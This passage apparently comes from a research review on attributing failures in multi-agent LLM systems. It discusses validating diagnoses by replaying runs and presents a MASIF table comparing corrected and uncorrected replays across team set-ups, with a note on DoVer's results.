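Labels for natural failures remain open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes much of the models' apparent weakness at this task to benchmarks that accept only one answer, and recommends collecting several diagnoses from different models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, like Ma and colleagues, don't accept a label from a finished transcript as proof of a cause. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a method that predicts causes without replaying every run if it had been validated against real replays. A developer could do this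 on a small scale by replaying a few dozen failures and checking whether the method's suggestions lead to successful corrections.

### Similar tests with teams of agents

No benchmark seems to compare diagnosers in this way on multi-agent runs. The closest study, *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026), tested one source of corrections on seven combinations of team and task. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked local errors that didn't seem to decide the outcome on their own. The researchers restored each run to a marked error and let the team continue, both with the original step and with Gemini's correction.

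The table shows how often replays of failed runs then succeeded, with 50 failed runs in each row:

| Team and task | No change | Corrected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| AG2, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| AG2, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
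| AG2, GSMPlus mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

The biggest gains were on multiple-choice exam questions, where a correction from a stronger model may simply have contained the answer. The corrections had no clear effect on the two kinds of long web task, including Magentic-One's GAIA runs, which are the most like the Yankees run.

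Huang and colleagues also replayed successful runs. When Magentic-One resumed one with nothing changed, it succeeded again only 36.7% of the time. Either the restoration lost something or the original successes depended heavily on luck. Either way, a ReplayRCA-style score for Magentic-One would probably need many more than five continuations per step.

The GSMPlus row is also relevant to DoVer, whose edited replays succeeded 49.0% of the time on the same benchmark, also with an AG2 team. Huang and colleagues' corrected replays succeeded about as often, but 42.1% of their unedited replays succeeded too. The two studies used different runs and team set-ups, so the 42.1% isn't a proper baseline for DoVer, but it suggests that many of DoVer's successful replays might have succeeded without an edit.
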